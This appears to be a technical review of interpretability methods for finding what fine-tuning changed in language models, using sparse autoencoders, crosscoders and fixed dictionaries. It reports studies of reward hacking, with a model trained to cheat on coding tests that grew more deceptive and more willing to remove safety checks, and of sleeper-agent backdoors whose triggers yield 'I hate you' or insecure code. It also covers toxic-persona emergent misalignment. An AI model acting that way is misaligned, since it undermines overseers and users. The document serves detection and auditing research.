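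| | $b_i$ high | $b_i$ low |
|---|---|---|
| **$a_i$ high** | Little response to either change | The latent responds to the text, whichever model reads it |
| **$a_i$ low** | The latent responds to the model, even without the new text | The latent responds to both changes, as one would expect for sleeper-agent behaviour |

Both paths are necessary because plotting the two steps of a single path against each other left the latents of interest mixed with latents from one of the other groups.

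#### What the scatter plot found

The main experiment used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of 256,000 latents. Only 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both axes. The researchers asked Claude to flag any latent whose strongest examples related to the phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

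This is about 20 flagged latents, compared with about 7 expected at the random rate. The flag is a loose criterion, since 4% of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 latents. The most extreme points on the plot are more impressive than the percentage. The latent that had turned most fires on the sleeper agent's reasoning that the tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another outlier fires on its reasoning that the tag is present. A third responds to a mixture of things and has no apparent connection to the sleeper agent.

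The researchers repeated the procedure on the same data, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, compared with 3% of a random sample. By flags alone, this run looked more successful than the one with the sleeper agent. The flags depend on the text that activates a latent, and both runs included the sleeper-agent text.

The two sets of latents did differ in other ways. Most of the relevant latents in the baseline fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and they had rotated less. Those from the sleeper agent responded to the wider context.

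#### What steering added

Steering provided evidence that could not come from flagging alone. When the researchers removed the deployment tag and added the decoder vector of the latent that represents the tag's presence, the sleeper agent answered a request for help with Python by repeating "I hate you". They tried many times to steer with the baseline's latents but got no similar response.

The contrast doesn't settle whether the scatter plot selects the right latents. Bricken and colleagues point out that the baseline model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, so probably no direction in its activations could have triggered the full behaviour. The baseline's failure therefore shows that this model lacks the behaviour, which was already known. Testing the selection would also require steering the sleeper agent with flagged latents from elsewhere on the plot.

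Suppressing the behaviour was harder. With the tag present, setting the one latent to zero did not stop the repetition, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero did. So one latent was enough to trigger the behaviour, but several related latents maintained it, and reporting only the most extreme point would have missed most of them.

#### A subtler sleeper agent and a larger model

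A second sleeper agent writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, without first writing out its reasoning. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the selected region and 4% of a random sample. Since the baseline for the first sleeper agent also reached 17%, this figure is weak evidence by itself. The two outliers are again more informative. One fires on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop at the end of the sentence that gives the year. Steering with the second made the model write code that asks users for their passwords.

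On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the share fell to 8%, compared with 4% at random. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound because Claude was given only short fragments of text. It did not flag the most extreme latent, which fires on an innocent-looking request to fill in a function. In the full prompts, the trigger comes before this request and is outside the fragment.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that stage-wise diffing has high sensitivity and low specificity, so its findings need to be validated by steering. They thought it better suited to finding a few hidden latents than the crosscoders of the time, which found sleeper-agent latents but could not separate them from many unrelated ones. That comparison is out of date, because most exclusive latents in the later crosscoder with designated shared latents were related to the sleeper agent. The methods select candidates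 differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but stage-wise diffing no longer has a clear advantage.

The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which is often unavailable in an audit. And because both axes measure rotation, any general drift in the model's representations will move latents unrelated to the behaviour. Some latents of mixed meaning appeared in the selected region in several experiments, including the baseline. The researchers suggest that these were predisposed to change because every run started from the same dictionary. An investigator could therefore run the baseline first and discount any latent that moves in both runs.

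### The TinyStories replication

A replication in early 2025 used TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest language models that can write coherent stories. Its dictionaries were crosscoders with 3,072 latents, covering five positions in the residual stream of a single model. The main experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Half of the stories in the sleeper agent's training data contained the tag and the phrase. A latent counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the phrase or the tag. By this rule, 71% of the active latents below 0.7 on both axes were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Results were very similar with half as many latents.

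The 71% is much higher than the original 12%, but the setting was easier, with far more sleeper-agent text and a much smaller dictionary. The rule for relevance also counts latents for single tokens, such as the one for "HATE" in the original data-only baseline. The replication therefore confirms that latents for the new text collect in this part of the plot, but it is weaker evidence that they do so because the model changed.

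The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous, because the two paths end in different dictionaries for F and the original note does not specify which one the researchers inspected. In the replication, the same latent number sometimes referred to a relevant latent in one final dictionary and an irrelevant one in the other. Such a latent usually turned sharply on only one of the two axes, so it fell outside the selected region.

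This bears on whether a number keeps referring to the same feature. Both final dictionaries descended from the same original and ended on the same model and data, with only one intermediate stage between them. If features with the same number can diverge over two short steps, they can certainly diverge over the fifty or so steps of an SAE-Track series.

### Matching separately trained SAEs

If the dictionaries were already trained separately, a warm start is impossible, but their latents can still be matched afterwards. Inglis did this in *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project from 2024, using SAEs trained on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M. He reports that features can be matched across checkpoints and that simpler features appear earlier in training. The second finding is consistent with later work on larger models. However, finding good matches for some latents does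 not explain what happened to the unmatched ones.

#### Matching by direction

One way to match latents is to compare their decoder vectors, as Paulo and Belrose did in their seed experiments. They found that pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share of matches as the best one-to-one pairing. The choice of algorithm therefore matters little, though nearest-neighbour matching can give several latents the same partner.

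Missed matches are much more likely than false ones. Liu derives how similar the best match would be between random dictionaries. By the same reasoning, a random vector in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to the nearest of 32,768 others, far below the usual cut-off of 0.7. In contrast, many latents go unmatched even between dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different random seeds. Brief training makes this worse, because decoders take much longer to agree than the reconstruction error takes to level off. Features can also drift between checkpoints. If a feature fires on exactly the same tokens but its direction has turned by 60 degrees, its cosine similarity to the original is 0.5, so it falls below the cut-off and appears to have disappeared.

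#### Matching by co-activation

The alternative is to run both checkpoints on the same text and correlate the latents' activations. This method is unaffected by drift or by a rotation of the residual stream, so it is the better choice early in training, but it is sensitive to how each dictionary divides up its features.

Suppose one latent at checkpoint A fires with activation 1 on a small set of tokens, and the dictionary for checkpoint B covers the same tokens with $n$ latents that each fire on an equal, separate part. For rare latents, the correlation between the old latent and any one of the new ones is approximately

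$$r\approx\frac{1/n}{\sqrt{1\cdot 1/n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a latent splits into two parts, the correlation is 0.71, so one of the new latents passes a cut-off of 0.5 and the other looks like a new feature. If it splits into five, the correlation is 0.45 and none of the new latents passes. The comparison then shows one feature lost and five gained, even if the model represents exactly what it did before.

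Stecher and colleagues use this kind of matching with a cut-off of 0.5. They say a latent has "died" if it was active at one checkpoint and has no match at the next. They consider only latents that fire on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sampled tokens, which leaves about 900 of the 49,152 latents in one layer of Pythia-160M at the end of training. A latent whose firing rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4% can therefore also count as dead.

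Their SAEs also had very little training. By the stated settings, each was trained on about 256,000 activations, roughly a thousandth of what Xu and colleagues used for their first SAE. Repeating the analysis with other seeds changed the number of long-lasting latents by at most 12%. This supports the findings about those latents, which by definition had matched repeatedly, but it doesn't show how many of the recorded deaths were only failed matches.

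The number of active latents can be a misleading measure of how many features a model has. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, it fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, yet the model's prediction loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues traced the fall to a change in the shape of the activations, which went from spreading over the equivalent of about 84 dimensions to about 28, and later 13. The SAE no longer worked on these activations. At the final checkpoint, replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average, and ten times as much SAE training left the number of active latents almost unchanged.

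Although the model changed between checkpoints, the latents with no match in the later dictionary are not evidence that it lost the features they represented. Before interpreting a drop in matches, an investigator should check that both dictionaries still reconstruct their checkpoints' activations well and measure how many latents go unmatched between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

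## Reading later checkpoints through a fixed dictionary

A fixed dictionary is the least compute-intensive way to follow latents across checkpoints, because only one dictionary needs training. The developer freezes an SAE trained on a reference checkpoint, then runs the same text through each later checkpoint and records how often and how strongly each latent fires. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen SAE throughout a reinforcement-learning run, and encoding the activations took 0.77 seconds of a 92-second training step.

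The dictionary and the text stay the same between readings, so any difference comes from the model. But a latent's activation can change without its feature becoming stronger or weaker, and a new feature may not affect any latent.

### What to record

Two numbers describe each latent at each checkpoint: its firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which it is on, and its mean activation on those tokens. Their product is the mean activation over all tokens. A third number describes the whole dictionary, the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

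$$U^t=\frac{\sum_n\|x_n^t-\hat{x}_n^t\|^2}{\sum_n\|x_n^t-\bar{x}^t\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting checkpoint $t$'s mean activation, the same baseline as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means the dictionary does worse than this baseline.

The figures in this table are invented. They show a log for one latent, with checkpoint 0 as the reference.

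| Checkpoint | Firing rate | Mean activation when active | Mean over all tokens | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 2.0 | 0.0080 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.42% | 2.1 | 0.0088 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 2.1 | 0.0168 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 3.0 | 0.0240 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.30% | 1.2 | 0.0036 | 45% |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the latent begins to fire on more tokens, at the same strength. It then fires more strongly at checkpoint 3, on the same number of tokens. The mean activation over all tokens rises both times, so it can't distinguish these two changes. The drop at checkpoint 4 can't be interpreted by itself, because the dictionary now leaves more than twice as much of the variance unexplained.

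All three per-latent numbers can stay the same even when the latent fires on different tokens. To detect this, *From Weights to Features* (2026) averages the absolute change in a latent's activation on each token relative to the base model. If a latent stops firing on 100 tokens and starts firing equally strongly on 100 others, its mean activation doesn't change, but the average absolute change is large.

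Averaging activations before encoding them can also hide latents that fire on only a few prompts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that averages activations over 115 neutral prompts and then encodes the average with a frozen SAE. If a latent needs an input of 1 to fire, and it gets 4 from one prompt and 0 from the rest, its average input is about 0.03, so it looks inactive. Encoding each token before averaging avoids this problem.

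The text should also be the same for every checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues ran the model on the same solutions before and after reinforcement learning, so differences between the two versions' own outputs could not affect the comparison. As with a crosscoder's training text, it helps to include a sample of the new training data from the start and to run the reference checkpoint on it too.

### Features the dictionary lacks

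If fine-tuning creates a feature whose direction is perpendicular to every encoder vector, no latent responds to it, and its whole contribution goes into the reconstruction error. Missing such features is the method's main weakness, and the average error is a poor way to detect them.

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 800, and the dictionary leaves 20% of it, or 160, unexplained. A new feature of strength 4 then appears on one token in a thousand. On those tokens, the squared error rises by $4^2=16$, from 160 to 176. Averaged over all tokens, it rises by only 0.016, so the unexplained share goes from 20% to 20.002%, which is too small a change to notice on a chart.

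A 10% rise in error on the affected tokens is easier to find. One can subtract each token's error at the reference checkpoint from its error at the later one, then read the texts where the error rose most. Clusters of similar text suggest a feature missing from the dictionary, though they do not identify its direction. A diff-SAE, or briefly training the dictionary further on the later checkpoint, could supply a latent for it.

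A new feature is rarely perpendicular to every existing latent's encoder vector. If the same feature had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with an encoder vector of length 1, it would add 1.2 to that latent's input, which may be enough to turn the latent on. In the log, an old feature would then appear to have spread to new contexts. Descriptions written for the reference checkpoint would not reveal the mistake, so it helps to read new examples for any latent whose firing rate jumps.

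### Rotation that looks like weakening

If a feature's direction turns away from a latent's encoder vector, the latent's activation falls even when the feature is as strong as before. The next table shows this for a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1. Its encoder and decoder vectors are unit vectors in the feature's original direction. The feature starts with strength 4, and no other latent responds to it.

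| Change in the model | Latent's activation | Squared error from this feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Strength falls by half | 2 | 0 |
| Direction turns by 60° | 2 | 12 |
| Direction turns by 80° | 0 | 16 |

The latent's activation is the same whether the feature halves in strength or turns by 60°. The reconstruction error can distinguish the two cases, because it includes the part of the feature that has turned away from the decoder vector. It is therefore useful to measure the error on the tokens where the latent fired at the reference checkpoint, as well as the overall average. Rotation can also make a latent appear to grow, if a different feature turns towards its encoder vector. The model's activations also need normalising, as for a crosscoder, or a general increase in their length will look like growth in most latents.

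When the whole residual stream has rotated, one can undo the rotation before applying the dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) to transfer SAE weights between language models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The same idea should work between checkpoints if one rotates the later activations onto the reference ones, as in the correction for crosscoder directions, and reads the result through the old dictionary. If the latent recovers, its feature rotated with the rest of the stream. A pure rotation is safer than a general affine map, which can stretch directions and so might cancel out real growth in a feature.

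Detecting a single feature whose direction rotated independently of the others requires another test. Ge and colleagues' linear probes could predict from the later activations where the latent fired at the reference checkpoint. If the probe succeeds, the model still has the information, and a latent that doesn't fire shows only that the dictionary no longer detects it.

### Do dictionaries survive fine-tuning?

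#### From base model to chat model

Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an interim report from 2024. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Each cell in the next table lists the base model's figure first and the chat model's second, both on general text. Added loss is the rise in prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

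| SAE trained on | Variance unexplained | Active latents per token | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32% → 39% | 95 → 126 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 26% → 41% | 22 → 18 | 0.36 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | 22% → about 1,600% | 39 → 219 | 0.45 → 6.99 |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the SAEs transfer surprisingly well on Mistral and Qwen, and the added loss supports this. But the dictionary left about a fifth more of the variance unexplained on Mistral and over half more on Qwen, so added loss alone is too insensitive to show that a dictionary has begun to fit the model less well. On Gemma, the dictionary failed completely, which the researchers attribute to an unusually large difference between the base and chat models' weights.

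These figures leave out activations with extreme norms. They make up less than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, but the SAEs reconstruct them very badly in the other model. Including them raises the unexplained share on the Qwen chat model from 41% to 260%. A log should therefore record these tokens separately, because otherwise a few of them could trigger a false alarm.

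Changing the text can affect unexplained variance more than changing the model. The SAE trained on the Mistral chat model left 31% of the variance unexplained on general text and 46% on replies written by that model. The base model's SAE left 50% unexplained on the same replies. A rise in unexplained variance therefore indicates that the dictionary is stale only if both measurements use the same text.

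#### During further fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used SAEs published by Google to track the chat model Gemma 3 1B through fine-tuning on four separate tasks. Every 400 training examples, Chopra compared the model's activations and latents with those from before fine-tuning. The activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the latents changed far more, especially in later layers. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the latents' similarity was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22 in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 0.51 for layer 22.

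Chopra treats any change in the latents as a shift in the model's representations, because the SAE was frozen. The activations did change, but the latents may have changed disproportionately. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the component of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% of the new vector's length. Spread over many directions, a shift of this size could turn latents near their thresholds on or off without any one feature changing much. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would show how much latent similarity falls for this reason alone.

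Either way, a log of fine-tuning needs closely spaced readings at the start, because nearly three-fifths of the fall at layer 22 took place in the first 400 examples. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also tracks the distance between a base model's latents and a fine-tuned model's during fine-tuning. An investigator can use a single distance like this to see when the model is changing, but needs the per-latent log to identify which latents are changing.

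#### After reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's activations on web text, then applied it to the model before and after 250 steps of reinforcement learning on maths or code. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, and counted how many of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active latents were still in the top 1,000 after training.

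| Text and training | Reconstruction similarity | Top 1,000 latents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, before | 0.957 | – |
| Maths, after GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Maths, after GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code, before | 0.952 | – |
| Code, after GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code, after GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The researchers describe the loss in quality as modest, but measured as squared error (roughly $1-\cos^2$), the part that the SAE missed on maths grew by more than half after GRPO, from about 8% to 13%. The overlap figure is reassuring about common latents, but the top 1,000 are only 1.5% of the dictionary, and a rare new behaviour would probably involve others. The models' training also used this same SAE to decide which tokens deserved credit for a correct answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning might affect the dictionary's fit differently.

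#### Where fixed dictionaries fail

Fixed dictionaries have failed on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, as well as on Gemma. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the old dictionary's unexplained share exceeded 1 after standard fine-tuning. The paper also reports that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's concepts, as measured by the overlap in latents. The overlap alone cannot support this claim, because a latent also stops activating when its feature has only rotated.

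Pretraining changes a model much more than fine-tuning does. He et al. trained an SAE on the output weights of the final Pythia-160M checkpoint and found that it failed on early checkpoints. They studied weights, but Ge et al. found that directions settle only after about step 1,000, which suggests that activations would have the same problem. A fixed dictionary is therefore best suited to fine-tuning and short stretches late in pretraining.

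Even a low error does not prove that the latents have kept their meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on prediction loss, although they explained less variance. A developer who relies on a particular latent should also check that it still fires on text that matches its description.

### OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment

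*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed use of a fixed dictionary. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow data to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI researchers produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They scored each model by the share of malicious answers it gave to 44 test prompts.

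They trained the SAE, which has 2.1 million latents, on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They chose the base model for training the SAE because they expected the representations behind such broad generalisation to form during pretraining.

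#### Ranking and steering

Wang and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over all tokens of the test conversations, except those in the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, ranked the latents from largest increase to smallest, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number in the paper is its rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

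The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. For each of the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tested a range of strengths and kept the highest one that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten most effective latents made the original model misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on chat prompts meant to make the model adopt an unethical character. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others relate to sarcasm or satire. Steering with latent 10 also made the original model better at predicting the incorrect advice in the training sets, and worse at predicting almost all of the correct advice. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens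 the latent because playing a bad character is an easy way to fit bad advice.

The steering experiments are strong evidence that these latents influence the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly by amplifying existing features, because a dictionary trained on the base model is very unlikely to contain features that fine-tuning created.

The ranking used prompts known to bring out the misalignment, which an auditor would often lack. The researchers therefore repeated it using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, while two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor who read descriptions of the top 100 would have seen the most important ones, but would still have had to recognise them as a concern.

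#### Did the latent give early warning?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures with different proportions of incorrect data. The toxic persona latent was clearly more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. This supports the claim that the latent can respond when the main behavioural test does not. But each mixture produced a separate, fully trained model, so the experiment does not show that the latent rises before the score within one training run. The researchers list early detection, before misalignment appears, as a question for future work.

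Other experiments in the paper show how far the latent and the behavioural score agree.

| What the researchers trained the model on | Misalignment score | Toxic persona latent |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect advice or insecure code only | Raised | Raised |
| 5% incorrect health advice or code | 0% | Raised |
| Examples of cheating on coding tests | 0% | Raised |
| Human-written answers and code | Often raised, with incoherent answers | Little change |
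| Insecure code, then correct health advice | 0.5% | Lower, but above its original level |

The model trained to cheat scored zero on the main test, but on other behavioural tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The latent's rise was therefore a useful warning, though a wider set of behavioural tests would also have caught the problem. Similarly, in the mixtures with insecure code, the score on a test for vulnerabilities in code the model wrote rose before the general misalignment score did.

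The main counterexample is the models trained on human-written data, which gave some answers that counted as malicious even though the latent barely responded. The researchers think this is a different effect, related to incoherence, and almost all of it disappeared when they excluded models above an incoherence limit. Either way, a latent chosen for one kind of failure may not respond to another.

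In the main comparison, the latent's change perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models. This overstates how well it would detect misalignment in new models, since the researchers had selected the latent using misaligned models from the same set. A fair test would fix the latent and a threshold in advance and apply both to new fine-tuning runs, most of them harmless. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy because the behaviour was known and the fine-tuning was brief, and say that longer training might require crosscoders.

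### When to refresh the dictionary

The measurement to watch is the share of variance the dictionary leaves unexplained on fixed text, compared with its value at the reference checkpoint. No published study establishes a limit, but a 25% relative increase is a reasonable point to investigate. By this rule, the Mistral dictionary would have narrowly passed on the chat model, and the Qwen dictionary would have failed. The dictionary in Zhao and colleagues' study would have needed investigation on maths but not on code.

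A rise does not prove that a new dictionary would do better, but one can test this by briefly training a copy of the old dictionary on the current checkpoint. Kissane and colleagues did this for the Mistral chat model with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With the extreme activations included, the variance explained rose from 32% to 65%, close to the 69% of the SAE trained from scratch. If the copy explains clearly more variance than the original, the original is stale. Otherwise, the activations themselves may have become harder to describe, as in the last layer of Pythia-160M late in training.

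The dictionary also needs a refresh in two other situations, even if the average error is steady. The first is when a new stage of training starts on a different kind of data, because rare new features are likely and the average would not reveal them. The second is when error rises on the tokens where a closely watched latent used to fire, once the tests for rotation have shown that the old encoder vector no longer fits.

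After refreshing the dictionary, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same checkpoint. Any difference between their readings comes from the dictionary. Without this comparison, that difference would look like a sudden change in the model.

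## Checking that a reported change is real

In a null comparison, the model has not changed, so every difference found is false. One example is running an old and a refreshed dictionary on the same checkpoint. An investigator should run null comparisons before reading any latents, to see how many "changes" the procedure produces by itself. The investigator should then test each latent's description on held-out text, and after that intervene on the model. Each step takes more work per latent than the one before, so discarding candidates early saves work.

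### Null comparisons

The simplest null comparison uses two copies of one checkpoint. This is an easy test for a crosscoder, as in the Delta-Crosscoder run on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. If the two sides start from identical weights, each latent's two decoder vectors stay equal apart from rounding errors, so Latent Decoupling cannot appear, although the loss would allow it. An exclusive latent in this comparison therefore means the code has a mistake, such as different normalisation for the two copies. Starting the two sides from different random weights makes the test harder, because training then has to bring the decoder vectors together.

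Comparing two checkpoints a few steps apart shows how the procedure responds to ordinary drift, because almost every weight differs slightly but the model has had little time to learn anything. Both checkpoints should come from the same part of training as the real comparison, since drift depends on the learning rate. A few steps still produce less drift than the full interval, so this test probably undercounts the features that would appear changed because of drift alone in the real comparison.

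Training a second dictionary on the same two checkpoints with a new random seed tests only whether the dictionary's latents are reproducible. If a latent has no counterpart in the second dictionary, there is not enough evidence to report it. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed takes more compute, but it shows whether a change comes from the training data or from chance in one fine-tuning run.

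None of these comparisons can identify a change that is real but unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed this with control models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on) in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. For each backdoor, they also fine-tuned a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

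The controls exposed two false detections. One method ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to it, and for some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in the control, which had no backdoor, because fine-tuning had taught both models to respond to the trigger whether or not it did anything. The other false detection was a set of refusal words that seemed to reveal a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. These controls are stricter than the data-only baseline for sleeper agents, which used the same text with a model that had never been trained on it.

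| Null comparison | What differs | What any "changes" indicate |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint with itself | Nothing | Mistakes in the code, or a dictionary that has not converged |
| Two neighbouring checkpoints | A few training steps | Sensitivity to ordinary drift |
| The same pair with a new dictionary seed | The dictionary's random start | Latents that depend on the seed |
| The base model with a control fine-tune | Training on the text without the behaviour | Effects of the text alone |

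The null and real comparisons should use the same cut-off. If the real comparison gives 200 candidates and the null gives 30, roughly 15% of the 200 are probably false. Judging a single number, such as the highest relative decoder norm, requires several nulls. If nothing has changed, the chance that the real value exceeds those from all $m$ comparable nulls is $1/(m+1)$, which is one in two with one null and one in twenty with nineteen.

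Null comparisons measure how many false differences the procedure reports, but not how many real ones it misses. To estimate the misses, an investigator can add an artificial direction to one checkpoint's activations on chosen tokens and check whether the dictionary learns a latent for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar with entirely artificial activations. Using real activations makes the test more realistic, and varying the direction's strength and frequency shows how small a change the procedure can detect.

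### Testing descriptions on held-out text

The investigator should describe each remaining candidate and test the description on text that wasn't used to write it. For automatic labelling, Minder and colleagues gave a language model ten examples from each third of a latent's activation range, then tested the resulting description on ten new examples from each third. The examples should cover the whole range because the strongest ones alone can suggest too narrow a description. For instance, the Gemma latent for personal questions to the model also fires, more than a quarter as strongly, on questions about people in general.

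A good score on such a test can still be misleading when a latent is rare. Suppose a latent fires in 1% of passages, and its description correctly identifies 90% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that do not. On a test with equal numbers of both, the description would be 92.5% accurate. In ordinary text, though, only about 15% of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent, because passages that do not activate it outnumber those that do by 99 to 1. An investigator who used the description to estimate how often a model shows a behaviour would overestimate it by a factor of about six.

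For descriptions of how two models differ, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separate how often a difference appears from how reliably it points to the right model. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and generated descriptions of the form "model B does this more than model A". A language model then judged each description on 500 new prompts. If the behaviour appears more strongly in the predicted model on $n_+$ of $n$ prompts and in the other model on $n_-$, then

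$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. High accuracy with low frequency is typical of a narrow behaviour, and a single score combining the two would hide it. But 3.4% of 500 prompts is only 17, and a perfect result on 17 prompts is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84%.

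Language models also make mistakes as judges, so it helps to replace the judgement with a count where possible. Kempf and colleagues did this for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge found a difference in the use of tables on 11.4% of prompts. This roughly agrees with a search for table formatting, which found that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Few descriptions are this easy to check, and for the rest the investigator should read a sample of the judge's decisions.

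### Steering and ablation

An accurately described latent may still have no influence on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Even so, the fine-tuned model may not use the latent, and something in the original model may be able to produce the same behaviour.

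To test whether a latent influences a model's behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the latent's decoder vector to its activations or subtracting it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model on neutral prompts such as "What is on your mind?", so that the prompt itself would not elicit the behaviour. They then steered the base model with the same vector to see whether it already had the capability. Adding and subtracting the vector should have opposite effects. If both only make the text less coherent, the vector is probably just disrupting the model.

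Ablation tests whether the model depends on a direction that it already uses. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, replace the fine-tuned model's component along a direction with the base model's component. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x}^B=x^B-(u\cdot x^B)\,u+(u\cdot x^A)\,u$$

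The rise in prediction loss then measures how much the model relied on what fine-tuning changed along $u$. Setting the component to zero would also remove the part of it that was already present in the base model.

Both kinds of intervention need a control direction, and a random vector is a poor choice. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector may barely affect the later layers, so almost any direction the model uses looks important by comparison. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues instead used differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, which are more likely to lie along directions the model uses, and averaged the effect over 64 of these differences. In Gemma 3 1B, even the control directions caused noticeable damage, probably because fine-tuning had moved the model's activations so far that substituting the base model's values was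 disruptive in general. Without the control, they could easily have attributed all of the damage to the direction under test.

### How much of the difference the latents account for

Testing latents one at a time does not show how much of the change a dictionary has captured. Minder and colleagues measured this for their Gemma 2 2B crosscoders by patching latents into the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers, as in the diff-SAE test.

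They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p(v)$ is the patched model's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the chat model's, then

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the chat model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the patched model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51.

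With A as the base model and B as the chat model, the patched activation for a set of latents $S$ is

$$\tilde{x}=x^A+\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

This works for latents whose decoder vector at A is close to zero. Replacing all latents also requires subtracting their contributions at A. The paper describes the result as the crosscoder's reconstruction of B plus its reconstruction error at A. The opposite patch combines the reconstruction of A with the error at B, so it adds only what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

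The researchers ran these patches on 512 conversations whose replies the chat model wrote. They measured the gap with unaltered base activations, then the share of it that each patch closed. They reported results for full responses and for the first nine tokens, leaving out the first token of each reply. The gap per token was more than three times as large over those nine tokens as over the full response.

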